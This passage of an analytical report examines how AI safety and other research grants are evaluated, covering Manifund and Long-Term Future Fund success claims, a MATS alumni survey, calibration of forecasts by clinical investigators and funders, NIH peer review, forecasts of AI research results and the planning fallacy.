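If the $7.6 million figure is right, one success has paid for the programme, whatever happened to the other grants. But the figure values a grant like a share in a company, and it credits Manifund with growth that might have happened anyway. In an earlier review, *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Manifund employee Jesse Richardson (not the Richardson who studied DARPA) thought Timaeus would probably have obtained its next round of funding regardless. He credited the grant with letting the group start several months sooner and with more financial security. A few months of extra work by a good research group is worth far less than a permanent share of everything it later does.

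Later funding is also only an indirect measure of results. Coefficient Giving's $160 million is strong evidence that an informed funder expects good work from the merged organisation, but it pays for research that mostly hasn't happened yet. Most of Manifund's other examples also rely partly on money raised or staff hired, though some include evidence of use. For example, Neuronpedia received $2,500, and DeepMind and Anthropic now use its tools for examining AI models.

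Manifund's list contains only successes, so it can't supply a base rate. Six good results would be impressive among 20 grants and much less so among 300. But Manifund publishes a dashboard of all its regrants, so an outsider could follow up on every one.

Richardson comes closer to a balanced review, since he discusses three grants he liked and three he thought less suitable. He calls his views low-confidence, and he judged the grants mainly on whether they suited a programme for small, early bets and less on whether they worked. None of the three less suitable grants was a known failure. One had paid for a magazine that was two weeks old, and the regrantor who backed that grant objected to its inclusion.

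Whether a grant counts as a success can also change after a review. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, a Manifund regrantor treats later funding from others as evidence of their own good judgment, and reports that most of their grantees received significant amounts. The main exception was ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, which had received the largest share of the budget. ChinaTalk has since obtained funding from Coefficient Giving and others and now has five full-time staff, which makes it a success by the regrantor's measure.

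### What MATS alumni report

Some AI safety grants pay for training, and the result is usually a person's career. MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people per cohort with experienced AI safety researchers, surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. MATS staff published the self-reported outcomes of 106 respondents as percentages by cohort. The table combines the cohorts into three groups.

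| Cohorts | Replies | Published at least once since MATS | Published at a top conference | Received funding since MATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 to 6.1 | 43 | 79% | 47% | 77% |
| 7.0 and 7.1 | 30 | 73% | 30% | 30% |
| 8.0 and 8.1 | 33 | 36% | 18% | 21% |
| All | 106 | 64% | 33% | 46% |

The newest cohorts had published less, as expected of people who had just finished. The difference may also come from who answered, if alumni who left the field years ago ignore such surveys. In that case, the rates for the older cohorts are less accurate than those for the newer ones, even though the older cohorts had more time to produce results.

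MATS warns that the survey attracted its more engaged and successful alumni and that the results are an upper bound on its impact. The error from nonresponse can be large. If 20 of a cohort's 100 fellows replied and 15 of those had published, the rate among respondents would be 75%, but the rate for the whole cohort could be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

The employment figures are even less reliable. In the text of the analysis, 50% to more than 80% of respondents in each cohort work at AI safety organisations, but in its table the range is 83% to 100%. The table also lists every respondent in the latest cohort as working at a leading AI company and 94% of them as working at an AI safety organisation, which is hard to believe even if some employers count as both.

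A publication is evidence of delivery, or of meeting technical goals if the conference is demanding. Neither a publication nor a job shows what the fellowship added. MATS offered places to about 120 of roughly 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort, and people who pass such a selection might have found good research jobs without the fellowship. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be a better test.

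### Why failures seldom appear in public

Sempere wrote an assessment of each grant but shared the full set only with some members of the fund. He worried that a public verdict could be unwelcome, stressful or wrong, and that people who had taken a sensible risk would suffer for it. He published two evaluations, both of grants that had met or exceeded expectations. His reasons for discretion are good, but keeping the assessments private prevents other people from checking the ratings or regrouping them under a stricter success criterion.

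Grantees also have reasons to stay silent. In Alexander's 2025 follow-up, a team that had been lobbying for a pandemic unit at the US drug regulator asked him not to discuss its progress, and he hinted that things were going badly. A group starting a biosecurity centre at Stanford also asked for privacy, though it thought its project had gone well.

When failures become public, it is often because a critic looked for them. In July 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund granted Lone Pine Games $100,000 for a video game about the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off. Almost two years later, a critic searched online and found no sign of the game. The fund manager who had assessed the application agreed that the grant seemed to have produced little, though something might still appear, and called it bad in retrospect. A colleague believed that the developer had worked the promised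 hours. The critic had selected grants that looked bad, so this case is no better a basis for estimating a success rate than Manifund's list of its best grants.

The fund had much of the information needed for a proper count, since its grantees submitted progress reports every six months. Its successor at EA Funds, the Transformative AI Fund, plans to publish quarterly reports that include aggregate assessments of its grants' impact. Publishing totals would protect individual grantees while giving other funders a base rate, provided the totals include grantees who stop replying.

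### Is a low success rate a good sign?

Sempere found a success rate of 30% to 40% disappointing, but he thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One commenter's first reaction was that so many good results meant the fund was not taking enough risk. A former IARPA director had the same worry about that agency's 70% transition rate.

The argument relies on hits-based giving. If the most valuable projects usually fail, a funder whose grants nearly all succeed has probably been avoiding them. The commenter who had reacted this way later argued more precisely that if a few grants produce most of the value, a selection process that favours safe and familiar projects may exclude those grants, and could in principle do worse than a lottery among the applicants. But the commenter didn't think the Long-Term Future Fund was that bad, and concluded that their first reaction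 had probably been a mistake, because the share of grants that beat or missed expectations has no straightforward implication in such a model.

Sempere argued that a low success rate is good news only under certain conditions. He imagined a bag containing sure things, golden tickets and duds. Drawing few successes suggests that the bag holds few sure things, which is good news only if the golden tickets and duds together are worth more on average than a sure thing. If impact is distributed more smoothly, with many small successes and a few large ones, he thought repeated failure should make a funder less optimistic.

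To see where the two views differ, suppose a funder has made 20 grants and believes they belong to one of three kinds of portfolio.

| Kind of portfolio | Chance that each grant succeeds | Value of a success, per dollar granted | Average return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | 80% | $2 | $1.60 |
| Long shots with large successes | 10% | $50 | $5.00 |
| Long shots with small successes | 10% | $2 | $0.20 |

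Two of the 20 grants succeed, and nobody has yet measured how valuable the two successes are. This result practically rules out the safe portfolio, but it can't distinguish between the two kinds of long shot, because both are expected to produce the same number of successes. If the funder initially gave the safe portfolio a 50% probability and each kind of long shot 25%, its expected return rises from $2.10 to $2.60 per dollar. If it instead gave 10% to the long shot with large successes and 40% to the other, its expected return falls from $1.38 to $1.16. With these values, the low success rate raises the expected return only if the funder thinks that a long-shot portfolio has more than about a 29% chance of being the kind with large successes.

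The funder could settle the matter by estimating the value of the two successes. Sempere's categories can't be used for this because they compare each grant with expectations, not with the value other grants produced. One commenter pointed out that the table would look the same if a single grant, even one of the disappointments, had produced 99% of the total impact. Another wanted an extra category for grants that did far better than expected. Sempere agreed that omitting total value was one of the weakest parts of his review.

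Funders do report very large successes. Alexander thinks the results of Good Ancestors alone go a long way towards repaying the cost of all ACX Grants, and Manifund makes a stronger claim for Timaeus. Both estimates came from the funder, at a time when it was deciding whether to run another round or asking donors to pay for one. An outside estimate of the value of a programme's three or four best grants would cost much less than a review of all its grants, and would do more to show whether a low success rate is acceptable.

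## How well applicants and funders forecast results

Reviews of past grants show how projects turned out, but they seldom include the probabilities of success that people estimated beforehand. Researchers and funders, mostly in medicine and philanthropy, have compared a few thousand forecasts by applicants, grantmakers and outside experts with the results. Applicants were far too optimistic about deadlines and moderately too optimistic about findings. Funders' forecasts were much closer to the results on average, but funders were only modestly good at telling which of their predictions would come true.

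### Scoring a set of forecasts

The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0.

| Project | Forecast | Outcome | Gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Success (1) | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| B | 70% | Failure (0) | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| C | 60% | Success (1) | 0.4 | 0.16 |

The Brier score is the average of the last column, 0.22. A perfect forecaster would score 0, one who always said 50% would score 0.25, and one who gave all three projects 67%, the share that succeeded, would score 0.22. The grantmaker therefore seems to have done slightly better than the second forecaster and about as well as the third.

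The AUC (area under the curve) measures only discrimination. It is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher forecast. There are two pairs here, because projects A and C succeeded and B failed. A ranked above B but C ranked below it, so the AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing. If the grantmaker had given B 50% instead of 70%, both successes would have ranked above the failure. The AUC would then be 1 and the Brier score 0.14.

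A Brier score is hard to judge without knowing the base rate. Someone who always forecasts the base rate scores 0.25 if half of all projects succeed, but 0.09 if one in ten does. A score of 0.20 is therefore respectable for projects that succeed half the time and poor for long shots. Statisticians split the score into three parts:

Brier score = base rate × (1 − base rate) + calibration error − resolution

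Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often events given that probability happened. Resolution, a measure of discrimination, is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall base rate. It is high when events with different forecasts happen at different rates.

The first section described two people forecasting 100 projects, of which 15 succeed. One gives every project a 15% chance and has a Brier score of 0.13. The other gives 80% to the projects that succeed and 60% to those that fail, and has a much worse Brier score of 0.31 despite an AUC of 1. Yet a funder who knew both records would prefer the second forecaster, because it could treat her 80% as near certainty and her 60% as near zero. Correcting poor calibration this way requires a record of past forecasts, and it can't make up for poor discrimination.

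### Investigators forecasting their own clinical trials

The best data on how well people forecast their own research come from medicine. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues emailed the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials, and 740 replied with forecasts. The investigators gave the probability that the treatment would show a statistically significant benefit on the trial's main measure (a positive result), that the trial would recruit as many participants as planned, and that it would close by the date in its registration. By June 2019, Benjamin and colleagues could check some of the forecasts.

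| | Positive result | Full recruitment | Closed on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials checked | 104 | 281 | 536 |
| Average forecast | 59.6% | 78.8% | 72.2% |
| Share of trials in which it happened | 43.3% | 42.7% | 13.4% |
| Investigators' Brier score | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Brier score from using a base rate instead | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Investigators' AUC | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The researchers took the base rate for positive results (48.3%) from Hay and colleagues' data on drug phases, and the base rates for recruitment and timing from thousands of trials in the same registry. Forecasts based on these rates would have been as accurate as the investigators' forecasts for results and much more accurate for recruitment and timing. Even a forecast of 50% for every trial would have been more accurate than the investigators' forecasts for recruitment and timing.

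More than half of the investigators gave full recruitment a chance of at least 90%, and 22% were that confident of a positive result. Such confidence in a positive result is hard to reconcile with how researchers plan trials. They often choose a sample large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting the benefit they expect, and the chance is lower for treatments that work less well than expected. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that forecasts above 80% should be rare.

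But the investigators usually gave higher probabilities of a positive result to the trials that went on to succeed (AUC 0.76). Lowering each of these forecasts by the average error of 16 percentage points would improve the Brier score from 0.25 to about 0.22, which is better than the base rate's score. Lowering every timing forecast by its average error, 59 points, would still leave a score of about 0.17, worse than the base rate's 0.14. These corrections use the outcomes of the same trials, so they would help a little less with new ones. It is therefore worth asking investigators whether a treatment will work and then lowering the probability they give, but their opinions on the schedule add almost nothing to the record of other trials.

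The registry's base rate for finishing on time may be too high. In the registry, 27.3% of trials had finished on time, twice the 13.4% among the trials in the survey. Benjamin and colleagues don't explain the difference, but they probably counted the two groups differently. The registry figure covers only trials with an actual completion date, whereas the survey figure also includes trials that had passed their planned date and were still open. Suppose 100 trials are due, of which 13 have finished on time, 35 have finished late and 52 are still running. The on-time rate is 27% of the 48 finished trials but only 13% of all 100. A funder who wants to know whether a new project will meet its deadline needs the lower figure. GAO's audit of DARPA programmes had the same weakness as the registry figure, because it covered only completed programmes.

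Only 16.7% of the invited investigators replied, so the results may not represent the rest, though those who replied resembled a random sample of those who didn't in publication record and most trial features. Respondents may not have thought hard about their answers, since the survey took five minutes and paid nothing, and nearly all the forecasts were multiples of five. Forecasts of recruitment and timing were somewhat more accurate for the trials with all three outcomes available, perhaps because trials that report early also run more smoothly. If disappointing trials take longer to report, the true rate of positive results is below 43%, and the investigators were more optimistic than the table suggests.

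They also had no money to gain from their answers, since they had already registered their trials and were replying to researchers rather than a funder. Grant applicants have a financial reason to give higher estimates.

New business owners seem to be at least as confident. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg surveyed 2,994 of them for *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (1988). 81% put their chances at seven in ten or better, and a third put them at ten in ten. They were less optimistic about other businesses like their own. About half of new US businesses close within five years, so many of the owners were probably too hopeful. But owners may define success as something other than staying open, which makes the size of the error hard to estimate.

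### Experts without a trial of their own

The investigators may have been optimistic because they were forecasting their own work. Outside experts do look better calibrated. *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results* (Doussau, Kane and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,217 forecasts by 148 specialists in breast and blood cancers about 25 ongoing trials. The specialists' Brier scores averaged 0.21 to 0.22 and their AUCs 0.70 to 0.73. They were about as good as the investigators at telling which trials would succeed, but their calibration error was 0.01, compared with 0.064 for the investigators' forecasts of positive results.

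Some of the specialists first practised on five completed trials and saw how accurate their forecasts were. This made no significant difference to their Brier scores, discrimination or calibration. A funder that gives its reviewers a similarly brief exercise should not expect much from it.

Jonathan Kimmelman, a bioethicist who also worked on both of these studies, and his colleagues asked cancer experts to forecast the results of more than a dozen trials. According to McGill University's *How well can you predict the outcome of clinical trials?* (2018), the predictions were not very accurate and, if anything, were too pessimistic. A funder that automatically cut every expert's probability by a third would make forecasts like these worse.

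It is also uncertain whether a personal stake causes the optimism. Benjamin and colleagues mention an earlier study of neurologists in which people working on a trial were no more optimistic about its treatment than independent experts were. The investigators and cancer specialists also forecast the results of different trials. Only 12 of the 104 trials with known results in the investigators' survey were for cancer, so the specialists' trials may have been easier to forecast.

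### Open Philanthropy's predictions about its grants

Grantmakers usually write their forecasts while recommending the grant, so they are not neutral, even though they don't run the project. At Open Philanthropy, they could add predictions to the internal write-up, such as a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two more European countries by a given date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analysed the 743 predictions that staff had scored as true or false by March 2022. Of these, 382 (51%) had come true, and the Brier score was 0.217.

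That is only a little better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. According to the post's notes, Open Philanthropy's resolution was 0.037, out of a possible 0.25. The formula above then gives a calibration error of about 0.004, far lower than that of the clinical investigators on any of their three questions. With an error this small, the average forecast can have been at most about seven percentage points away from the 51% that came true, so the staff as a group had little overall bias toward optimism.

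The grantmakers' discrimination was weaker. Prieto reports that staff produced most forecasts in seconds or minutes. He relays a colleague's view that people can become well calibrated by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, whereas better resolution requires gathering information about each case. Prieto was unsure whether the extra time would be worth it. Untrained volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, had a similar score of 0.21. But they answered different questions and could update their forecasts as news came in, so this doesn't show that the grantmakers were equally skilled.

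Prieto found that only slightly more than half of the predictions made with over 90% confidence came true. There were just eight such predictions, so presumably five were correct. If the eight were independent and each had a 95% chance of coming true, five or fewer would do so less than 1% of the time. The predictions were therefore probably overconfident, unless several failed for a shared reason, but eight are too few to show by how much.

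A reader of the post argued that the overconfidence extended beyond this group, because events with forecasts below 20% had happened too often and those with forecasts above 70% too rarely. Open Philanthropy fitted a line through the ten groups of forecasts and got a 95% confidence interval of 0.77 to 1.00 for its slope. A slope of 1 is perfect, and a lower slope means that forecasts are too extreme. Forecasts that are too extreme, unlike optimistic ones, overstate the chance of likely events and understate the chance of unlikely ones, so moving every forecast a little towards 50% would help, but lowering them all would not.

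The people who made the predictions also chose the events and usually scored the results, so they could have biased the results in their own favor at both steps, perhaps without noticing. Of the 1,345 predictions that had come due, 602 had no score. Staff had marked 115 of these as not assessed, and the other 487 were overdue, often because the grant was still active and staff would score the predictions at renewal. The share of predictions that came true would be 28% if all 602 turned out false and 73% if they all turned out true.

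The 51% is not a success rate for grants, because staff predicted all kinds of events, including unlikely ones and some that depended on Open Philanthropy itself, such as whether it would want to renew the grant. Prieto's examples are mostly about hiring, milestones and other signs that a grantee is doing what it promised.

Predictions about distant events were about as accurate as those about near ones. Prieto suspects that staff avoided long-range questions that looked too hard. If so, the result is no reason to trust a five-year forecast made only because a grant model required it.

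### GiveWell's predictions

GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 forecasts that its researchers made in 2021–2023, of which 198 had results. The errors followed the same pattern as Open Philanthropy's, with forecasts slightly too low for events GiveWell considered unlikely and slightly too high for those it considered likely. For example, events given a 10% to 20% chance had an average forecast of 17% and happened 25% of the time.

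GiveWell found a clearer problem with timelines, which its own staff and the organisations it funds were often optimistic about. In January 2022 it made a grant for water chlorination and gave a 60% chance that its estimate of the programme's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023. By then it had too little new data to update the estimate, so it could not score the forecast. Such cases can make a funder's record look better than it is, because projects that have fallen behind are missing from the 198 results.

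GiveWell intended to repeat the analysis every year. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a newer scoring of its predictions. Neither set of results separates forecasts of delivery from forecasts of later effects, so a funder can't tell whether grantmakers' forecasts about the use of research are as well calibrated as their forecasts about hiring.

### How well peer review predicts results

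Public agencies mostly rely on panels of scientists, who score applications without stating probabilities. Such scores can't be checked for overoptimism the way a forecast of an 80% chance of success can, but researchers can test whether applications with better scores produce better results.

At NIH, a percentile score of 5 places an application roughly in the best 5%. Li and Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 NIH grants funded between 1980 and 2008, and found that those with better scores led to more publications and citations. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 of these grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds applications with worse scores. Among these, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. The AUC for predicting whether a grant would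 have more citations than the median was 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

The two analyses are compatible because reviewers can tell strong applications from weak ones but can hardly rank the strong ones. A funder should therefore hesitate to give a grant a higher probability of success just because the panel liked it slightly better than another application that also passed. Fang and colleagues suggest that NIH could identify the best fifth of applications and then choose among them by lottery. New Zealand's Health Research Council already used a lottery for some exploratory grants.

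The conclusion that scores have minimal value within the top fifth depends on what a funder wants to predict. The fitted line falls by 9.6 citations for each percentile point, so a grant at the first percentile would average about 180 more citations than one at the twentieth, a large difference given that the median grant had about 128. The scores are poor predictors of whether a particular grant will beat the median, but they may still help a funder who cares about the average, which depends heavily on a few highly cited grants.

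Some of this difference may have causes other than the reviewers' judgment. Papers now receive more citations than they did in 1980, and recent grants tend to have better scores because funding has become more competitive. NIH also often cuts the budgets of grants that it funds despite a worse score. These changes over time and the budget cuts could each link scores to citations even if the reviewers had no foresight, although an earlier analysis found that the year of the grant did not affect the relationship.

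Citations are also an imperfect measure of success. They show that other scientists noticed the work, which is closer to use than to delivery, but an author can cite a paper in passing or to criticise it. Neither analysis covers the applications that NIH rejected, so neither can show how many good projects the reviewers missed.

### Asking reviewers for probabilities

An essay from the Good Science Project proposes that agencies such as NIH ask reviewers for the probability that a project will reach particular milestones, and later score those forecasts for accuracy. An agency could then learn which reviewers are well calibrated. It could also compare forecasts from before and after a panel discussion to see whether discussion improves accuracy. An agency that claims to fund risky projects could check whether it does, since an average forecast of 80% for funded projects would suggest otherwise.

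Recorded probabilities would also help when reviewing past grants, because people who know how a grant turned out tend to say they expected it all along. Sempere had no recorded probabilities when he reviewed the Long-Term Future Fund. If the fund had published a 10% chance of a specified result for each of 23 grants, he could have compared the number that achieved it with the two or three expected.

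One commenter on the essay objected that whether a project succeeded is often a matter of judgment, even after it ends. If researchers set out to improve a process and end up with a method that works equally well under certain conditions and costs 7% less, two reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether the project succeeded. The commenter also worried that scoring could push agencies towards projects with vaguer goals, because a clinical trial with a 5% chance of success looks like a likely failure even if it is an excellent use of money.

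Few reviewers would make enough forecasts to be judged individually. A perfectly calibrated reviewer who gives ten proposals an 80% chance each would see six or fewer succeed 12% of the time, so that result would not be enough to show that a reviewer is too optimistic. An agency could more easily measure the calibration of all its reviewers together and correct their forecasts as a group.

Wu's *Predicting Progress* describes a small trial of using forecasts in proposal review, run by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, and Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. In 2023, specialists wrote 19 reviews of five life-science proposals. Each proposal had one milestone that its authors felt confident of reaching and a more ambitious one. Reviewers estimated the chance of reaching each milestone before 2031, assuming that the project would receive $50 million over five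 years.

| Proposal | Average forecast for the confident milestone | Average forecast for the ambitious milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 41% |
| 2 | 88% | 36% |
| 3 | 68% | 34% |
| 4 | 72% | 47% |
| 5 | 55% | 40% |

On average, reviewers forecast a 73% chance of reaching the milestones that authors were confident about and a 40% chance for the ambitious ones. Nobody can say whether these forecasts were accurate, because they only apply if someone funds the projects, and the federation had no money to give. The exercise mainly showed that reviewers could do the task without training and that two-thirds of them had something positive to say about it, though some felt they were guessing.

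Some reviewers also noticed that a team could technically meet a loosely worded milestone without achieving much, for example by screening a large library of genes badly. Such a loophole raises the probability of success but lowers its value, so someone other than the applicants should help write the milestones.

Funders can publish their probabilities without waiting for agencies to change peer review. GiveWell publishes its forecasts on its grant pages and has put some of its questions on Metaculus, with $2,250 in prizes for useful comments. Anyone can check these forecasts, including those GiveWell has not yet scored. Open Philanthropy's post gave only overall results and a few examples, so outsiders can't check whether staff scored themselves fairly.

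### Forecasts of AI research results

Researchers have recently tested forecasts of AI research, which is closer to AI safety than medical trials and health programmes are. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from conference papers and asked which had performed better on a set of standard tests. They recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, to judge 45 pairs on topics that included AI alignment. Five people with relevant experience judged each of these pairs.

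The majority of the five experts chose the better method in 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance. Like an AUC, this percentage measures discrimination, or how often a forecaster ranks the better of two projects higher. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 63%, so the experts may have had some skill. Wen and colleagues describe the pairs as a challenging subset, and the experts spent about nine minutes on each. Experts may do better when they investigate a proposal for days, or when the alternatives differ more in quality.

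Agreement among the experts did not indicate that they were right. On average, 75% of individual answers matched the majority's, a rate Wen and colleagues compare to agreement among reviewers at a leading AI conference. But five people answering by coin toss would match their own majority about 69% of the time. When a funder's advisers mostly agree about a proposal, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem. The experts were also often misled when the losing method was the more mathematically complex one, and such complexity could make a weak grant proposal look impressive too.

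AI systems may be able to learn the task from past results. Wen and colleagues trained a language model on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search the literature. It chose correctly in 64.4% of the experts' 45 pairs and 77% of a full set of 1,585, while models without this training did little better than chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) also reports 77% accuracy, for a much smaller trained model on pairs from public rankings of AI methods. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 61% without the training.

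Mule and colleagues drew the ideas for training and testing from the same years, so the 77% does not strictly measure how well the model forecasts future research, though they report that the skill carried over to newer work in other fields. The language models in both studies are also all older than the best current ones. More importantly, of the criteria for success, a test score is closest to meeting technical goals, and the better of two methods can still go unused. Skill at choosing between two methods also doesn't show that a model can give a calibrated probability of success for either.

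Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested something closer to a funder's decision. They randomly assigned 43 research ideas that experts had already rated to researchers, who spent about 100 hours carrying out each one. Human researchers had produced 19 of the ideas and an AI system had produced 24. Other experts then rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

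| Average rating, from 1 to 10 | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Once the work was done, the effectiveness of the human ideas matched expectations on average, but their overall rating fell by 0.6 points. The AI ideas fell by almost two points on both measures. Before the work, experts had rated the AI ideas significantly higher than the human ideas. Afterwards, the AI ideas scored lower, though this difference could be due to chance. As more applicants use AI to write proposals, funders may find that a convincing description is weaker evidence of a good project than it used to be.

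Experts' ratings of human ideas were accurate on average, but not for individual projects. Si and colleagues found that ratings before and after the work were only weakly correlated in most cases. AI ideas that were rated more exciting beforehand even tended to be rated less exciting afterward. As with peer review at NIH, the experts had little ability to pick out the best projects in advance.

Judging by the reviewers' comments, one reason is that many rated the ideas assuming the experiments would work. One wrote that a project would deserve publication if it succeeded but that its success was very hard to predict. Such ratings reflect how valuable a project would be if it succeeded, so a funder who treats high ratings as evidence that it will succeed is relying on a judgment the reviewers did not try to make. Finished projects also revealed weak comparisons, poor measurements and high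 computing costs that reviewers had rarely considered when rating the written ideas.

All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models, which are cheap and quick to test, so larger AI projects could show a different gap. The study also gives a base rate for delivery, though from a small sample. Of the 66 researchers who agreed to carry out an idea within three months for pay, 43 (65%) finished. Of the other 23, one dropped out because the idea was too vague to carry out and the rest had personal reasons, so judging only the quality of the ideas would have missed nearly all of these failures.

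### Which forecasts are inflated

People overestimate their chances of success in some forecasts but not in others. The table compares average forecasts with results, and includes the drug laboratory from Mansfield's data. The last column is the factor by which a grant model would overstate expected value if it used the forecasts unadjusted.

| Who made the forecast | Event | Average forecast | How often it happened | Overstatement |
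|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical investigators | The trial closes by its planned date | 72% | 13% | 5.4 times |
| Clinical investigators | The trial recruits everyone it planned to | 79% | 43% | 1.8 times |
| Clinical investigators | The treatment shows a significant benefit | 60% | 43% | 1.4 times |
| Staff of a drug laboratory | The project eventually meets its technical goals | 81% | 76% | 1.1 times |
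| Open Philanthropy staff | Various events connected with a grant | Within about 7 points of 51% | 51% | 0.9 to 1.1 times |

Forecasts are least accurate about whether a project will deliver by a stated date. People tend to underestimate how long work will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy, and GiveWell found this tendency in its own forecasts and its grantees' plans. An applicant can be roughly right that a project will work, as the drug laboratory's staff were, but badly wrong that it will work by the end of the grant. A grant model uses the probability of success by a given date, so its estimate is subject to the larger error.

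Applicants' forecasts of technical results were too high by a factor of 1.1 to 1.4, while cancer experts' forecasts for other people's trials were sometimes too low. Funders' forecasts need little correction on average, but those above 90% deserve suspicion.

There is much less evidence on how well people forecast whether anyone will use the work or whether it will change anything. Open Philanthropy's predictions include some such outcomes, such as a grantee helping to secure more than 20 commitments from companies to stop using eggs from caged hens, but the published scores combine them with predictions about hiring. The reviewers who rated AI ideas often skipped the question of whether the method would work. For AI safety grants, nobody seems to have published a scored set of forecasts for any of the four success criteria, so a funder has to base any correction to its forecasts on data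 from fields where success is easier to define.

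## Tests of whether reference classes improve forecasts

In the 1970s, psychologists proposed that people correct for optimism about their own projects by starting from the record of similar ones. A base rate would have been more accurate than clinical investigators' own forecasts of their deadlines. Researchers have since tested parts of this remedy in experiments, which suggest that it can remove optimism about deadlines. There is much less evidence that it helps people tell which projects will succeed, and hardly any evidence from new kinds of research.

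### Kahneman and Tversky's correction

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) named the planning fallacy and proposed an explanation for it. People who plan a project think about its steps and neglect how long similar projects took. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no strike occurs and the weather is normal. Each problem is unlikely, but if ten independent problems each have a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Planners who add a margin for delays usually add too little, because they stay close to their first estimate. Kahneman and Tversky noted that people often underestimate even when they are penalised for it, so wishful thinking can't be the whole explanation.

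They proposed a correction in five steps, which they illustrated with an editor forecasting a book's sales:

1. Choose a reference class, such as other books on the same topic.
2. Estimate the average and the spread of results in that class. Here the average is 4,000 copies.
3. Ask the expert for an intuitive estimate. The editor likes the manuscript and says 12,000.
4. Estimate how well such intuitions predict results. If the editor could tell which of two manuscripts would sell more 80% of the time, the index of predictability is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.
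5. Start from the class average and move that fraction of the way to the intuitive estimate: 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

An editor who picked the better seller half the time would have an index of zero and should forecast 4,000 for every book. The same steps work for a grant's schedule. Suppose an applicant plans to finish in 12 months, similar projects took 24 months on average, and the funder can tell which of two projects will finish first 65% of the time. The index is 0.3, so the forecast is 24 − 0.3 × (24 − 12), or about 20 months.

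The formula suits quantities such as sales or months, but it can make a well-calibrated probability less accurate. The cancer specialists in the previous section ranked trials correctly about 70% of the time, which gives an index of 0.4. With a class average of 40%, the formula would cut a forecast of 70% to 52%, even though their stated probabilities were already close to the observed frequencies.

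Kahneman and Tversky expected experts to object that the corrected forecasts would almost never predict an exceptional result. They replied that an imperfect forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labelling many others as exceptional. A funder that practises hits-based giving can accept this, because it doesn't expect any single grant to succeed.

The two psychologists had some experience with the procedure but warned that nobody had evaluated it systematically. They offered it as a suggestion for better practice.

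### The textbook project

Kahneman gives the best-known illustration in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he led a team in Israel that was writing a school curriculum and textbook on decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long it would take to submit a finished draft. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared after reaching the same stage. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated their own team slightly below average. Fox had known this when he gave his own estimate, which was as hopeful as everyone else's. The team carried on and finished the book eight years later, but the education ministry never used it.

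Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside view in this case a fluke that shouldn't count as evidence. The record was one man's memory of a few teams, and accounts of it differ. *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes another version, which Kahneman co-wrote, that puts the chance of failure at one in two. For a grant model, the difference between a 60% and a 50% chance of completion is small compared with the team's original error of not considering failure at all. Fox's figures covered only completion, so the team couldn't have used them to predict that the ministry would lose interest.

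### Experiments with students

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) tested the explanation in five studies. In the first, 37 psychology students near the end of an honours thesis predicted when they would submit it. The 33 who finished before the researchers stopped keeping records had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Only 30% of all 37 students finished by their predicted date. When asked to assume that everything went as badly as possible, the students predicted 48.6 days on average, and fewer than half finished even by their own worst-case date.

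Smaller tasks produced the same error. In the second study, students predicted that a piece of academic work would take 5.8 days, and it took 10.7. They were 74% confident of meeting their predictions but met 37% of them. Telling some of the students that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference, which suggests that the students believed their forecasts. *Backward planning* reviews later research that found similar optimism in many personal, academic and work tasks.

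In the third study, students thought aloud while making their predictions. About 71% of their remarks were about plans for the task, 7% about their past experience and 3% about problems that might arise.

The fourth study is the closest to a direct test of the outside view. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks, and randomly assigned them to three groups. The control group predicted when they would finish. The second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. The third group did this too, but also worked out when they would finish if they behaved as usual, and described how that could happen.

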